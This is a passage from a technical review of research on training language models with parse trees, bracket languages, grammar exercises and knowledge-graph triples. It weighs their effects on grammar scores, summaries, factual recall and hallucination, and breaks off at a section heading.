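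BLiMP also favours the method in a way that ordinary use would not. The parser reads each complete sentence before the model scores it from left to right. The model is not given unfinished phrases, but how the parser groups the earlier words can still depend on later ones. The trees may also look odd when a sentence is ungrammatical, which would help the model identify the bad sentence in a pair. The BLiMP score therefore measures the model and parser together, with some advance information about the sentence.

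If a model were writing its own answer, the parser would have to analyse incomplete sentences and update the tree as the answer grew. Gao and colleagues did not test open-ended generation, and they acknowledge that reliability may differ there.

None of these fine-tuning experiments measured truthfulness on open questions. MMLU comes closest, since many of its questions require facts, and the trees raised Qwen's score by 0.9 points over ordinary LoRA. But every question lists the right answer among four options, so the model doesn't have to produce the fact, and it gets no credit for declining to answer when it doesn't know. The news summaries in Nguyen and colleagues' study were free text, but they were scored on overlap with a reference summary, so an invented detail might lower the score very little. Anyone who has already fine-tuned a model with and without parses could test both versions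 on TruthfulQA with a small fraction of the compute used for training.

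## Pretraining on text together with its parse trees

A syntactic language model learns words and sentence structure together from the start of training, whereas fine-tuning with parses begins with a model that has already learned grammar from plain text. An early example was the recurrent neural network grammar of 2016. Researchers have since applied the idea to transformers, the type of network behind today's large models. If explicit structure helps a model learn from text, experiments with these models should show it.

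### Predicting words and brackets together

A parser first assigns a constituency tree to every sentence in the training text. A program then linearises the trees, and the model learns to predict the next token, whether that is a word or a bracket. Here is "Cats chase mice" in plain form and in two bracketed forms, simplified by leaving out the noun phrases around single words:

```
Plain text:       Cats chase mice
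Single brackets:  (S Cats (VP chase mice VP) S)
Double brackets:  (S Cats (VP chase mice VP) VP) S) S)
```

Each bracket and its label form one token, so the three versions have 3, 7 and 9 tokens. The extra closing brackets in the last version come from a design that needed two steps to finish a phrase, and they add no information about the sentence.

If x is the sentence, y its tree and z₁ … z_T the bracketed sequence, the model gives the sentence and tree together the probability

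p(x, y) = p(z₁) × p(z₂ | z₁) × … × p(z_T | z₁ … z_T₋₁).

For the single-bracket version, this multiplies the probability of opening a clause by the probability of "Cats", then by the probability of opening a verb phrase, and so on. Training raises this product, so the model has to learn where phrases begin and end as well as which words come next. The brackets may also make the words easier to predict. After "(VP", for example, a verb is much more likely than a noun.

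A plain-text model gives a probability to the sentence alone. To get the same quantity from a syntactic model, one has to add up the probabilities for every possible tree:

p(x) = Σ p(x, y), summed over all trees y.

"The senator attacked the reporter with the camera" has two natural trees, because either the senator or the reporter may have had the camera. Suppose a model gives the sentence a probability of 3 in a trillion with one tree and 1 in a trillion with the other. The sentence's probability is then the sum, 4 in a trillion, and scoring only one tree would underestimate it. In practice there are too many possible trees to sum over, so researchers usually use about 300 likely ones from a parser. This partial sum can't exceed the true probability, so a syntactic model's measured perplexity can't be lower than its true perplexity.

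### Should a model see inside finished phrases?

A transformer uses attention to draw information from other tokens. With ordinary causal attention, each token can draw on all the tokens before it, including brackets. Sartran, Barrett and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Grammars*, restricted this with a structural mask, which blocks some of the earlier tokens. Their model handles a phrase as follows:

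1. Each word or opening bracket can draw on the phrases that are still open and on summaries of the phrases already finished.
2. At the first copy of a closing bracket, the model draws only on the parts of that phrase and combines them into one vector, the summary.
3. At the second copy, the model draws on the wider context again and predicts the next token.
4. Later tokens can use the summary but not the individual words inside the phrase.

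The closing bracket appears twice because finishing a phrase takes two attention operations, and each token performs only one per layer. In "The reporter that the senator attacked admitted the error", the model would compress the whole subject into one vector before reaching "admitted", as a recurrent neural network grammar does, and any detail missing from that vector would no longer be available.

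The researchers trained models with 252 million parameters on about 40 million words of news. The table gives averages over 100 training runs for each design. The grammar score comes from tests of whether a model's surprisal rises and falls where it should under the rules of English grammar.

| Model | Perplexity, single sentences | Perplexity, documents | Grammar score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain text | 31.2 | 23.1 | 69.5 |
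| Trees, causal attention | 29.8 | 22.1 | 80.2 |
| Trees, structural mask | 30.3 | 26.3 | 82.5 |

Adding parse trees to the training text raised the grammar score by more than 10 points, and most of that gain remained without the mask. When Sartran and colleagues replaced the correct trees with reversed trees or trees that always branched the same way, the grammar scores fell below those of the plain-text model, with or without the mask.

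The mask hurt prediction most on whole documents. Compared with the unmasked tree model, it typically lowered the probability of the correct next word by about 5% for common words and 42% for the rarest ones. It also hurt prediction more when the correct word had appeared in an earlier sentence than when it had appeared in the current one. This is worrying for factual writing, because names and numbers are often rare and have to match what came before.

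Zhao, Xve and colleagues (2025), in *A Systematic Study of Compositional Syntactic Transformer Language Models*, compared 16 designs that compress phrases into summaries. Half of the designs hid the words inside finished phrases. Hiding the words raised perplexity in all eight pairs of designs that differed only in this respect. It also lowered the score for word overlap with a reference summary by 2.7 to 4.3 points in the four pairs they tested on summarising BBC articles. The design with the highest grammar score, 82.4, produced the worst article summaries.

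The best summaries came from a simpler model that used brackets and causal attention, with no special step for compressing phrases. It scored 20.9, against 18.8 for plain text. But the tree models also received parses of the articles, so some of their advantage may come from those parses rather than from better writing.

Liu, Ji and colleagues (2026) found the same trade-off in *Does Traversal Order Matter?*, which tested different ways of ordering the brackets. Masking finished phrases raised scores on BLiMP, a grammar test, by up to 2.1 points in nine comparisons but lowered summary scores by 2.3 to 3.7 points. These results favor leaving the mask out of models meant to reproduce facts from a long text, even if their grammar is slightly worse.

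### Scaling up to a billion parameters

All of these models were small. In October 2026, Wang, Tu and colleagues ran a much larger test in *A Scaled-Up Empirical Study of Syntactic Language Models*. They began with 12 configurations, one trained on plain text and 11 on text with brackets. Some versions had single, double or triple closing brackets, and others left out the opening brackets, merged neighbouring closing brackets or shuffled all the brackets. They also tried the full structural mask, two weaker masks, and mixtures in which half the attention heads used one pattern and half another.

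The experiment covered 12 configurations with 100 million parameters and eight of them with 500 million, all trained on BBC News articles. Brackets with causal attention produced the best summaries at both sizes. At 500 million parameters, the double-bracket model scored 23.6 on summaries and 83.7% on BLiMP, while the model with the full mask scored 20.7 and 83.3%. The plain-text model scored 23.1 and 72.3%. Mixing attention patterns gave the lowest perplexity but did not improve the summaries.

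Causal attention also works with standard fast software, so the researchers used it for their largest models, which had 1 billion parameters and trained on about 100 billion tokens of educational web text, not counting the brackets. The evaluation covered 11 multiple-choice tasks on subjects such as common sense, school science and general knowledge, and two grammar tests.

The multiple-choice tasks used a cloze format, which *OLMES* (Gu, Tafjord and colleagues, 2024) recommends for small models that have not yet learned to answer with a letter. The model receives a question followed by "Answer:", and the evaluator measures the probability of each possible answer coming next. For the tree models, Wang and colleagues added up the probabilities of the answer's words but not its brackets. In a separate check on eight tasks, including the brackets lowered average accuracy by 2.2 points for single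 brackets and 0.6 for double brackets.

### Pause tokens as a control for extra computation

Brackets give the model extra computation as well as information about syntax. At each additional token, every layer produces another vector that the model can use when it predicts the next word. A model trained on text with parse trees could therefore beat a plain-text model without using the syntactic information.

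Pause tokens offer a way to test this explanation. *Think before you speak* (Goyal, Ji and colleagues, 2023) trained a 1-billion-parameter model on text with a meaningless token inserted at random places, then added 10 or 50 copies of the token after each question. The token contained no information about the question and added only 1,024 parameters, but the share of exactly correct answers rose by 18 points on SQuAD, a reading test, and scores also rose on two tests of factual recall. Adding pauses only during fine-tuning produced weaker and less consistent gains, so a fair control has to use them in pretraining too.

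Wang and colleagues did this by placing one or two pause tokens after each text token. Single brackets made the text about 2.4 times as long, compared with twice as long for one pause. Double brackets made it about 3.2 times as long, compared with three times for two pauses. The tree models therefore used slightly more computation than the pause models they were matched with. The table gives the results at 1 billion parameters.

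| Training text | Average of 11 tasks | BoolQ | MMLU | BLiMP | Second grammar test |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 53.20 | 58.65 | 36.79 | 79.65 | 88.01 |
| Single brackets | 53.56 | 63.85 | 36.88 | 81.79 | 89.95 |
| Double brackets | 55.88 | 67.55 | 37.76 | 80.98 | 89.00 |
| One pause | 55.17 | 65.41 | 37.70 | 80.83 | 86.54 |
| Two pauses | 55.80 | 63.39 | 38.38 | 80.36 | 86.59 |

Double brackets raised the average by 2.68 points over plain text, but two pauses, which carry no information about syntax, raised it by 2.60. Single brackets carried the same syntactic information as double brackets but raised the average by only 0.36 points, which makes the case for trees look even weaker. The single-bracket model was also significantly worse than the one-pause model on six tasks and significantly better on none.

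Equal averages don't prove that brackets and pauses work the same way. The double-bracket model was significantly better than the two-pause model on BoolQ and significantly worse on HellaSwag, the common-sense test. The other nine differences were not significant. Without BoolQ, the two-pause model would have the higher average, 55.04 against 54.71. The significance tests account only for uncertainty from the choice of questions. Training the same model again might give somewhat different scores, which matters when the averages are this close.

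Extra computation explains less of the improvement in grammar. The best tree model beat plain text by 2.1 points on BLiMP, while the best pause model beat it by 1.2. On the second grammar test, both tree models scored higher than plain text and both pause models scored lower. The tree models' small lead may come partly from the parser, which supplied up to 300 candidate trees for each sentence on BLiMP. The plain-text and pause models had no such help.

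### What happens when the brackets are shuffled

Pause tokens have no labels, so they can't show whether the mere presence of labels such as "VP" is useful. For this purpose, the researchers trained a 100-million-parameter model on text with shuffled brackets:

```
(S VP) Cats (VP chase S) mice
```

Shuffling the brackets leaves the word order and the number of brackets unchanged, but the brackets no longer show which words belong together. If a gain remains after shuffling, it probably doesn't depend on the tree.

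| Training text, 100 million parameters | BLiMP | Summaries | BoolQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain | 70.77 | 22.02 | 66.70 |
| Single brackets | 80.95 | 22.84 | 68.07 |
| Shuffled brackets | 67.77 | 21.56 | 68.08 |

Shuffling eliminated the gains in grammar and summary writing, so both required correctly placed brackets, not just extra tokens and labels. One weakness of the BLiMP comparison is that the shuffled model learned from text full of brackets but had to score plain sentences, which may have lowered its BLiMP score.

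On BoolQ, however, shuffled brackets did just as well as correct ones, which suggests that the improvement on that task at this size had nothing to do with syntax. Wang and colleagues did not train a 1-billion-parameter model on shuffled brackets, so nobody has checked whether the larger BoolQ gain would also appear with them.

### Did trees improve factual knowledge?

The most promising result for truthfulness is on BoolQ, where double brackets raised accuracy from 58.65% to 67.55%, though BoolQ mostly tests reading. *BoolQ* (Clark, Lee and colleagues, 2019) paired yes-or-no questions from Google searches with Wikipedia passages that contain the answers. One question is whether the San Jose Sharks have won a Stanley Cup, and the passage mentions that they reached the finals once and lost. The model has to infer the answer from the passage and doesn't need to remember it. An improvement would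 therefore be closer to better faithfulness to the passage than to better factual recall.

The plain-text model was also an unusually weak baseline. "Yes" is the right answer to about 62% of the questions, so a program that always said yes would beat it. The double-bracket model scored 8.9 points higher than the plain-text model but only about 5 points higher than that program would.

Earlier results on BoolQ do not show a consistent advantage for trees either. After fine-tuning on the task, the 500-million-parameter models scored 70.5% with plain text, 70.1% with single brackets and 68.4% with double brackets. The larger models were not fine-tuned on BoolQ and saw only three worked examples. Double brackets may have helped the 1-billion-parameter model work out how to do the task, which it could also have learned through fine-tuning.

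MMLU is closer to a test of stored knowledge, because its questions cover 57 subjects and do not come with a passage. Double brackets raised accuracy from 36.79% with plain text to 37.76%, a statistically significant gain. Two pauses raised it to 38.38%, which was not significantly different from the double-bracket result, so there is no sign that syntax helped with knowledge beyond the effect of extra computation. The two-pause model also scored higher on both sets of school science questions, but again not significantly.

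For comparison, Gu and colleagues tested plain-text models of several sizes in 2024, under slightly different conditions:

| Plain-text models | BoolQ | MMLU |
|---|---|---|
| Three models of about 1 billion parameters | 51–64 | 31–34 |
| StableLM 2, 1.6 billion | 82.3 | 40.4 |
| Llama 3, 8 billion | 87.5 | 66.6 |
| Llama 3, 70 billion | 91.7 | 79.8 |

StableLM 2 was only a little larger than the models with trees, but it did far better on BoolQ without them. Training data and procedure can evidently matter much more than brackets. The Llama models did better still, and current models score far higher than those. A gain from 59% to 68% at 1 billion parameters therefore gives little evidence about whether brackets would help a model that already answers most of these questions correctly.

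Wang and colleagues did not use TruthfulQA or any other truthfulness benchmark. All 11 tasks were multiple choice, with no credit for declining to answer. The smaller models' summaries were free text, but word-overlap scores can't show whether they were faithful. So we don't know whether any of these models made fewer false statements when writing freely.

### Would trees help a much larger model?

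The advantage in grammar was much smaller at 1 billion parameters. Single brackets raised BLiMP accuracy by 10.2 points at 100 million parameters and 10.5 points at 500 million, but by only 2.1 points at 1 billion. Three model sizes are too few to predict whether the benefit would soon reach zero as models grow.

The models differed in training data, tokenisers and training settings as well as size, and Wang and colleagues warn that comparisons between these experiments do not isolate the effect of size. The 500-million-parameter models were trained on 0.8 billion tokens of news, not counting brackets, while the 1-billion-parameter models had more than a hundred times as much text on a wide range of subjects. The extra text may have reduced the benefit of trees more than the extra parameters did. In an earlier set of runs on BBC text with many repeated articles, the 500-million-parameter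 tree model scored lower on the second grammar test than the 100-million-parameter one (63.1 compared with 81.4).

For a developer, though, it may not matter much whether size or text was responsible. Today's large models have far more of both, and each gives a model more opportunity to learn grammar without parse trees, so adding the trees is unlikely to improve grammar much. They could still help with rare or difficult constructions, and an average over many sentence pairs could hide that effect.

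On the second grammar test, Transformer Grammars scored 82.5 in 2022, while Chinchilla, a plain-text model with 70 billion parameters, scored 79.7. Sartran and colleagues concluded that greater scale alone could not make up for the missing structure. But the 1-billion-parameter plain-text model in the 2026 study scored 88.0 on tests from the same collection. The averages are calculated slightly differently, but a plain-text model evidently doesn't need 70 billion parameters to do well on these tests.

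The averages for the 11 tasks are a poor basis for predictions in either direction. The researchers compared trees with pauses on these tasks only at 1 billion parameters, and one size can't establish a trend. A convincing test would require training separate models on plain, bracketed and pause versions of the same text at each of several sizes, and measuring their truthfulness.

### The price of training with trees

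The most obvious drawback is that adding parse trees makes the text longer. With single brackets, the 100 billion tokens of web text became about 233 billion. With a similar amount of computation, a developer could train a plain-text model on more than twice as much new text, or train a larger model. Pauses are a good control for finding out why brackets help, but a plain-text model with more text or more parameters would be a fairer comparison for someone deciding how to use a fixed amount of computation. The 2026 study did not include that comparison.

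Tree models also generate text more slowly. Zhao and colleagues measured 5.6 milliseconds per token for their plain-text model and 50.9 for their ordinary tree model. Designs that compress phrases took between 26 and 84 milliseconds. The tree models were slower partly because they had to track two candidate continuations, but they also had to generate the brackets.

Huang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *GiLT*, use a dependency graph instead of brackets. As each word appears, their model predicts its links to earlier words, then adjusts its attention according to how many links each earlier word has, how far away it is in the graph and how deep it is. The model generated 43 tokens per second, compared with 53 for a plain-text model and 24 for a model that adds structural tokens. With the best type of graph, it scored 79.7 on the second grammar test, against 72.1 for the plain-text model.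 Size doesn't explain the gain, because a plain-text model with slightly more parameters scored 71.8. On a tenth of BLiMP, however, GiLT beat the smaller plain-text model by only 0.6 points. Huang and colleagues did not test factual accuracy.

This model predicts its own graphs after training, but its training text still needs a parser. The bracket models in the 2026 study also needed one during evaluation, including for the worked examples and every possible answer. That parser was trained on news, so it may have made more mistakes on the varied web text used to train the largest models. The researchers did not measure how parsing errors affected the results.

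Some models learn to build trees without a parser. In *Understanding Syntactic Generalization in Structure-inducing Language Models*, Arps, Sajjad and Kallmeyer (2025) trained three such designs several times on the same text, changing only the random starting conditions. The trees varied considerably between runs. This approach saves the work of parsing the text, but a developer can't choose which grammatical analysis the model learns.

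The 2026 study covered only English, which has unusually good parsers and a lot of training text. In a language with less text, a model trained on plain text might learn less of the grammar, so adding parse trees might help more. But the parser would probably also be worse.

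## Pretraining on formal languages and grammar exercises

Two other methods add structure to pretraining without a parser. One trains the model first on an artificial language made only of brackets, then on ordinary text. The other uses simple programs to turn ordinary text into exercises, such as putting shuffled words back in order. Both can raise test scores, although the bracket language may help for some reason other than teaching grammar.

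### Starting with brackets

The artificial language k-Dyck, named after the mathematician Walther von Dyck, has k types of bracket. Every closing bracket must match the most recently opened bracket that is still open. Shuffled k-Dyck drops this nesting rule, so pairs may cross, but each bracket still needs a partner of the same type:

```
1-Dyck:            ( ( ( ) ) )
3-Dyck:            ( [ { } ] )
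Shuffled 3-Dyck:   ( [ { ] ) }
Neither:           ( [ { ] )
```

The pairs resemble grammatical links between words. In "The reporter that the senator attacked admitted the error", the link between "senator" and "attacked" sits inside the link between "reporter" and "admitted", like ( [ ] ). Crossing links are rarer in natural languages, but Swiss German has them.

Hu, Petty and colleagues (2025), in *Between Circuits and Chomsky*, proposed that a useful artificial language should have hierarchical structure and also be easy for transformers to learn reliably. Shuffled k-Dyck should be easy because a model can check a string by counting. For every bracket type i and every position t,

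openedᵢ(t) ≥ closedᵢ(t),

and the two counts must be equal at the end of the string. Ordinary k-Dyck is harder because the model also has to keep track of the order in which the brackets opened.

The procedure, called pre-pretraining, begins with a program that writes random bracket strings, opening or closing a bracket with equal probability at most steps. A new model trains on these strings for 500 steps, or about 33 million tokens. It then trains on web text as usual, starting from the parameters learned on the brackets. The table gives results for models with 160 million parameters after 10,000 steps of web text. Loss is the average surprisal per token, so lower is better. The last column comes from passages that repeat a list of nouns, where a good model should predict the second list easily.

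| First phase | Loss on web text | BLiMP | Loss on repeated lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3.780 | 71.0 | 3.393 |
| Other web text | 3.754 | 71.0 | 3.354 |
| k-Dyck | 3.743 | 71.9 | 3.338 |
| Shuffled k-Dyck | 3.741 | 71.8 | 3.297 |
| Random numbers | 3.798 | 71.2 | 3.409 |

Shuffled brackets lowered the loss by 0.039, so the model typically gave the correct next token about 4% more probability. But using web text instead of brackets in the first phase achieved two-thirds of that reduction. Both phases began with a gradual increase in the learning rate, so part of the benefit may come from this extra warm-up rather than the brackets.

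The best-known result comes from a model with 1 billion parameters. Trained only on web text, it used 1.63 billion tokens. When it also trained on brackets, it reached the same loss after 1.10 billion tokens in total, about 33% fewer. But in the smaller models, the benefit of shuffled brackets peaked at 500 steps, and longer bracket phases made the model worse at predicting text.

### Does the model reuse what it learned?

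A transformer has many attention heads, which each draw information from earlier tokens in a different way. After the bracket phase, Hu and colleagues looked for the half of the heads that mattered most for predicting brackets. They then trained the full model on web text and switched off the other half. With the remaining heads, the model did better at predicting text and judging grammar than it did with random halves or with the half that had mattered less for brackets. It still did worse than with all its heads, so it also relied on heads outside this group.

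This is good evidence that the model reuses something from the bracket phase, but it does not show that the reused skill is grammar. A head that looks back for an open bracket might later look back for a name or a number. Hu and colleagues also report this test only for models that started with brackets, so heads formed during a first phase of web text might remain just as important.

The rule that brackets must match seems to matter, because sequences that copied the local statistics of shuffled Dyck but not its matching rule helped less than shuffled Dyck itself.

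### How reliable is the 33% saving?

The 33% figure comes from a single run, as Riazhskykh, Luu and Bojar (2026) point out in *Instability of LLM Pre-Pretraining*. The model was also trained on only 1.6 tokens of text per parameter, when 20 or more is normal. A method that speeds up the start of training might look much better in such a short run than in a full one.

Riazhskykh and colleagues repeated the experiment in six European languages with several model sizes, training each setup with three random seeds. For their smallest models, they tried 48 combinations of natural language, bracket language and tokeniser. Brackets helped with all three seeds in 20 combinations and hurt with all three in 6. In the other 22, whether they helped or hurt depended on the seed. English benefited most often, improving with all three seeds in seven of its eight combinations. The researchers expected shuffled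 brackets to be most useful for languages with many crossing dependencies, but found no reliable relationship.

The size of the benefit is more encouraging in larger experiments. Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues (2026), in *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior*, trained models with 500 million to 7 billion parameters on up to 100 billion tokens. They compared a first phase of shuffled brackets with no first phase in 12 combinations of model size and training data, using ten tests of reading, science, common sense and word prediction. Brackets raised average scores by at least 0.6 points in nine combinations, with a mean gain of 1.6 points across those nine. At 3 billion parameters, brackets saved at least 21 billion tokens. A first phase of ordinary text changed the average by only −0.2 to +0.4 points, depending on model size, so the extra warm-up does not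 explain these gains. However, most configurations were run only once, which is a weakness because results varied so much between seeds in the smaller study.

### Grammar or retrieval?

Yamaguchi, Inaba and colleagues found no consistent evidence that the gains came from better grammar. Models with higher scores on the ten tests did not reliably have higher BLiMP scores. The gains appeared only when the first phase improved long-range retrieval, which they measured with repeated noun lists like those in the earlier study. Their first phases included tasks without nested structure, such as deleting repeated items from a sequence.

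The original results fit this explanation fairly well. Shuffled brackets raised BLiMP accuracy by 0.8 points, about the same as the variation between runs, while the improvement on repeated lists was many times larger than that variation. The individual BLiMP scores also fit the grammar explanation poorly. Accuracy on irregular word forms, which have little to do with nesting, rose from 87.9% to 92.1%. Accuracy on filler-gap dependencies, which link a word such as "what" to a distant gap in the sentence, fell from 70.5% to 68.9%.

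Matching brackets is a retrieval task because the model has to look back for brackets that are still open. Better retrieval could make a model's answers more faithful by helping it copy names and dates correctly from a document, but neither study tested faithfulness or truthfulness. Brackets contain no facts, so training on them can improve factual answers only by changing how the model learns from later text or uses information in the prompt.

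### Small corpora and rare constructions

The idea that structure helps most when text is scarce resembles the poverty of the stimulus argument in linguistics. According to this argument, children hear too few examples of some constructions to infer the right rule, so they must be born with a bias towards it. In *A Unified Assessment of the Poverty of the Stimulus Argument*, Yang, Bisazza and colleagues (2026) tested whether added biases help language models learn four such constructions from 10 million words, a low estimate of what a child hears by age five.

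Binding determines what words like "herself" can refer to. In "The boy said the girl likes herself", "herself" has to refer to the girl. Question formation requires moving the right verb to the front, as in "Will the man who did read the book leave?" Island constraints forbid questions about certain parts of a sentence. One can ask "Who did he trust after seeing Jack?" but not "Who did he trust Jack after seeing?" The contraction "wanna" is possible in "When do you wanna laugh?" but not in "Who do you wanna laugh?"

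Yang and colleagues first trained some models on shuffled brackets. Others used tree-guided attention, in which distances in a dependency tree influence how much each word draws on the others. This method needs a parser during training, unlike the bracket phase. A third group started with a strong bias toward recent words, which faded during training.

Tree-guided attention produced the best scores on BLiMP and two other broad grammar tests. On the four target constructions, differences between methods were smaller and less consistent. Trees helped with binding and question formation but not with islands. Brackets helped with islands when combined with the preference for recent words. The comparison is imperfect because the tree-guided models trained on separate sentences and the bracket models on longer stretches of text. Since BLiMP also uses separate sentences, this difference may have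 favoured the trees.

Training on more text helped with some of the same constructions. Without any added bias, transformers averaged 53% on binding after 10 million words and 73% after 100 million, but they did not improve on question formation. GPT-5.4, tested by prompting, scored above 90% on every construction, so large models hardly need these biases.

### Turning ordinary text into exercises

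The second method, L2T, mixes ordinary text with exercises that a program creates from it. Yamaguchi, Mi and Aletras (2026), in *Enhancing Linguistic Competence of Language Models through Pre-training with Language Learning Tasks*, designed 14 types: four involve characters, five involve words, two involve sentences and three involve longer passages. The program cuts documents into chunks of about 512 tokens and applies one randomly chosen exercise to each chunk. These simplified examples show how four of them work:

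| Exercise | Input | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Count characters | The senator attacked the reporter | 33 |
| Correct typos | The senatpr attacked the reporter | The senator attacked the reporter |
| Restore word order | The attacked senator the reporter | The senator attacked the reporter |
| Fill in the middle | First and third passages | Second passage |

The model learns by predicting every token of the exercise, including the input. The original text supplies the answer, so no parser or human annotator is needed. However, the exercises do not teach the model to prefer true statements, because the correct answer to a typo exercise keeps any false claim in the original. The word-order example is also ambiguous, because the same words could form "The reporter attacked the senator". Only the surrounding text or knowledge of the event can show which version is right.

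Yamaguchi, Mi and Aletras trained models with 500 million and 1 billion parameters on 100 billion tokens each, in two settings. In the separate setting, plain text and exercises came from different documents. The exercise model trained on about 36 billion tokens of plain text and 64 billion of exercises, while the text-only baseline trained on 100 billion tokens of plain text. In the shared setting, both models used the same 42 billion source tokens. The exercise model trained on them once as plain text and again as exercises, while the baseline trained on the plain text repeatedly until it reached 100 billion tokens.

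The table includes the average change on 11 general tests and the change on ARC, a multiple-choice test of school science.

| Model and setting | BLiMP, text only | BLiMP, exercises | General tests | ARC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 500 million, separate | 78.6 | 80.2 | −0.87 | −1.0 |
| 500 million, shared | 78.1 | 80.9 | −0.03 | +1.1 |
| 1 billion, separate | 79.0 | 80.8 | −0.07 | −2.0 |
| 1 billion, shared | 78.9 | 81.2 | −1.38 | −4.2 |

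The −0.03 is an average of the published scores, although the paper's text gives a gain of 0.15.

BLiMP accuracy rose by 1.6 to 2.8 points in all four comparisons, so the gain is unlikely to be due to chance. Accuracy rose most on islands, by 6.9 to 11.3 points. Filler-gap accuracy did not improve consistently, and accuracy on ellipsis, the omission of repeated words, fell slightly in every comparison.

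It is less clear that the exercises work by drawing attention to sentence structure. In shorter runs with one exercise type at a time, nine of the 14 types led to higher BLiMP scores than plain text did. One of the nine was counting characters, which does not require working out which words belong together. Restoring missing spaces lowered accuracy on word forms by up to 33 points.

### Do grammar exercises displace facts?

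The 1-billion-parameter model lost the most in the shared setting, and Yamaguchi, Mi and Aletras suggest that the exercises took the place of repeated exposure to facts. With 100 billion training tokens, the baseline went through the 42-billion-token source text about 2.4 times. The exercise model saw each document once in plain form and spent the remaining 58 billion tokens on exercises. If rereading a fact makes it easier to recall, the baseline should do better on questions such as those in ARC.

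This trade-off is plausible, but the exercises do not remove the facts completely. A character-counting exercise contains the whole passage intact, and the model learns to predict that passage. Many other exercises contain a damaged passage followed by the correct one. The facts therefore still appear, though in an unusual format and sometimes with errors in the input.

The test scores also suggest that the loss extends beyond factual knowledge. Scores fell in all four comparisons on HellaSwag, where the model must choose the most sensible continuation of a text, and on LAMBADA, where it must predict the last word of a passage. Neither is mainly a test of stored facts. The scores may have fallen because the exercises leave the model with less practice at continuing ordinary text.

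Yamaguchi, Mi and Aletras cite an analysis of different mixtures in support of their explanation. Using the 500-million-parameter model, they varied the share of exercises and compared each version with the text-only baseline. ARC fell by 1.0 point with the default mixture, labelled 50% exercises, by 4.7 points with 75% exercises, and by 23 points with no plain text. The model clearly needs ordinary text, but most of the loss came when the share of exercises rose from 75% to 100%. A model trained only on exercises might do badly on ARC because it has rarely seen normal prose, even if it has encountered the relevant facts.

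The analysis also used only the separate setting, where the text-only baseline did not reread its documents, and it did not include the larger model, which had the 4.2-point drop in the shared setting. It therefore can't show whether losing repetitions caused that drop.

Each configuration had just one training run, so chance could account for some of the difference. On COPA, a small test of cause and effect, the larger model scored 5 points higher with the exercises in the separate setting and 4 points lower in the shared one. But on BoolQ, the larger model in the shared setting scored higher with the exercises (58.0%) than with text only (40.7%). Both BoolQ scores are below the 62% that always answering "yes" would get, so neither is good evidence about what the models know.

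A better test would be to train several pairs of 1-billion-parameter models in the shared setting, with different seeds, and then question them on facts whose frequency in the source documents is known. If the exercises displace facts, accuracy should fall most on facts the models need to reread to learn, and less on facts that appear in many documents.

Developers may be able to avoid most of the trade-off. With 25% exercises, the 500-million-parameter model still gained 1.9 points on BLiMP, and larger shares produced similar final scores. The grammatical advantage also appeared within the first 5 billion tokens. Yamaguchi, Mi and Aletras therefore suggest using exercises only at the beginning, leaving most of pretraining for ordinary text. They have not tested this schedule.

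## Training on facts as triples or in reordered phrases

The methods covered so far make sentence structure explicit, and none of them clearly improved factual recall. Training on a knowledge graph instead makes the structure of the facts explicit. The graph stores facts as triples, which contain no nested clauses or ambiguous pronouns, so a model trained only on triples has no grammar to parse incorrectly. Any false answers it still gives must have other causes.

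### Teaching a model a knowledge graph

Hron, Culp and colleagues (2024), in *Training Language Models on the Knowledge Graph*, trained models from scratch on Google's knowledge graph. They wrote each triple as a string, with special tokens to mark the subject, the relation and the object. With capitals standing in for those markers, a record would look like this:

```
SUBJECT Australia RELATION capital OBJECT Canberra
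```

The models learned to predict every token in these strings. To test a model, the researchers supplied a subject and a relation and let it write the object. An answer about a training fact counted as a hallucination if the training set did not list that object for that subject and relation. For facts outside the training set, they checked the answer against the held-out records.

This definition measures agreement with the graph, so a model that repeated one of the graph's mistakes would pass. *Innovation* (2026) notes that a theoretical framework by Adam Kalai and Santosh Vempala has the same feature. In that framework, a fact is anything the source of the training documents can contain, with no separate notion of truth.

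The models had between 3.15 million and 1.61 billion parameters, not counting the vectors that represent individual tokens. The smallest dataset had about 6.5 million triples, and some models went through it 200 times. The largest and longest-trained model still hallucinated on about 5% of the facts it had seen. Some of these hallucinations came from sampling at temperature 1, where a model picks each token at random according to its probabilities. At temperature 0, where a model always picks the most likely token, the rate fell to about 1.5%, but the models then gave fewer of the correct objects when a relation had several, such as a paper's authors.

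Every model was wrong at least half the time on unseen facts. Nobody can work out most birth dates or album track names from other facts, and the test did not let the models decline to answer.

Models needed 20 or more passes through the data to get close to the lowest hallucination rate for their size, whereas developers usually pretrain with one or a few. The extra passes eventually made the models worse on unseen facts. Larger models hallucinated less, but trained hallucination detectors were worse at finding the errors that remained.

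Hron and colleagues did not train a matching model on the same facts in ordinary sentences, so their results can't show whether triples work better than text. The results do show that a model can give false answers even when its training data has no difficult grammar and no statements that contradict the graph.

### Why larger fact sets made results worse

When the researchers increased the dataset to about 65 million triples, models of the same size hallucinated more after the same number of passes through the data. More text usually improves a language model because text repeats the same facts and patterns in many places. But each triple occurs only once per pass, and most can't be inferred from the others, so the model has to memorise more facts with the same number of parameters.

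Lu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Scaling Laws for Fact Memorization of Large Language Models*, found a similar pattern with real company records, such as a firm's founding date or legal representative. The number of facts a model could memorise with about 95% accuracy grew in proportion to its size. It also grew with repeated passes over the training data, levelling off at about 1,000. With fewer than about 35 passes, the models could hardly memorise any set of facts that accurately. Lu and colleagues estimate by extrapolation that a model would need a trillion parameters and 100 passes to learn all 15 billion triples in Wikidata, a public knowledge graph.

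More recent work suggests that such studies underestimated the models because they trained too briefly and tuned too few settings. Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?*, trained one-layer models on up to 49,920 random triples, with as many as 40,000 passes. They then looked for the narrowest model that could learn every fact, where width means the number of values in each token's vector. For N facts, the best fit was

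width ≈ 2.76 ln(N + 80.6) − 10.09.

Doubling a large set of facts therefore adds only about 2 to the width. But the formula doesn't count the vectors for entities. Every entity in these experiments has its own token and vector, and at the largest size those vectors made up 99% of the parameters. When all parameters are counted, the larger models stored a little over 2 bits per parameter, close to the 2 bits that Basareh and colleagues cite from *Physics of Language Models* (2024). Total model size therefore still has to grow roughly in proportion to the number of facts.

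The new results matter more for training. Hron and colleagues' largest model had almost 250 parameters for each triple in the smallest dataset, so it probably had enough capacity to store the facts and failed to learn some of them for another reason, such as too little training. However, 40,000 passes over the data are feasible only for a small dataset like the artificial one, not for billions of facts.

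### Why rare facts cause errors in any format

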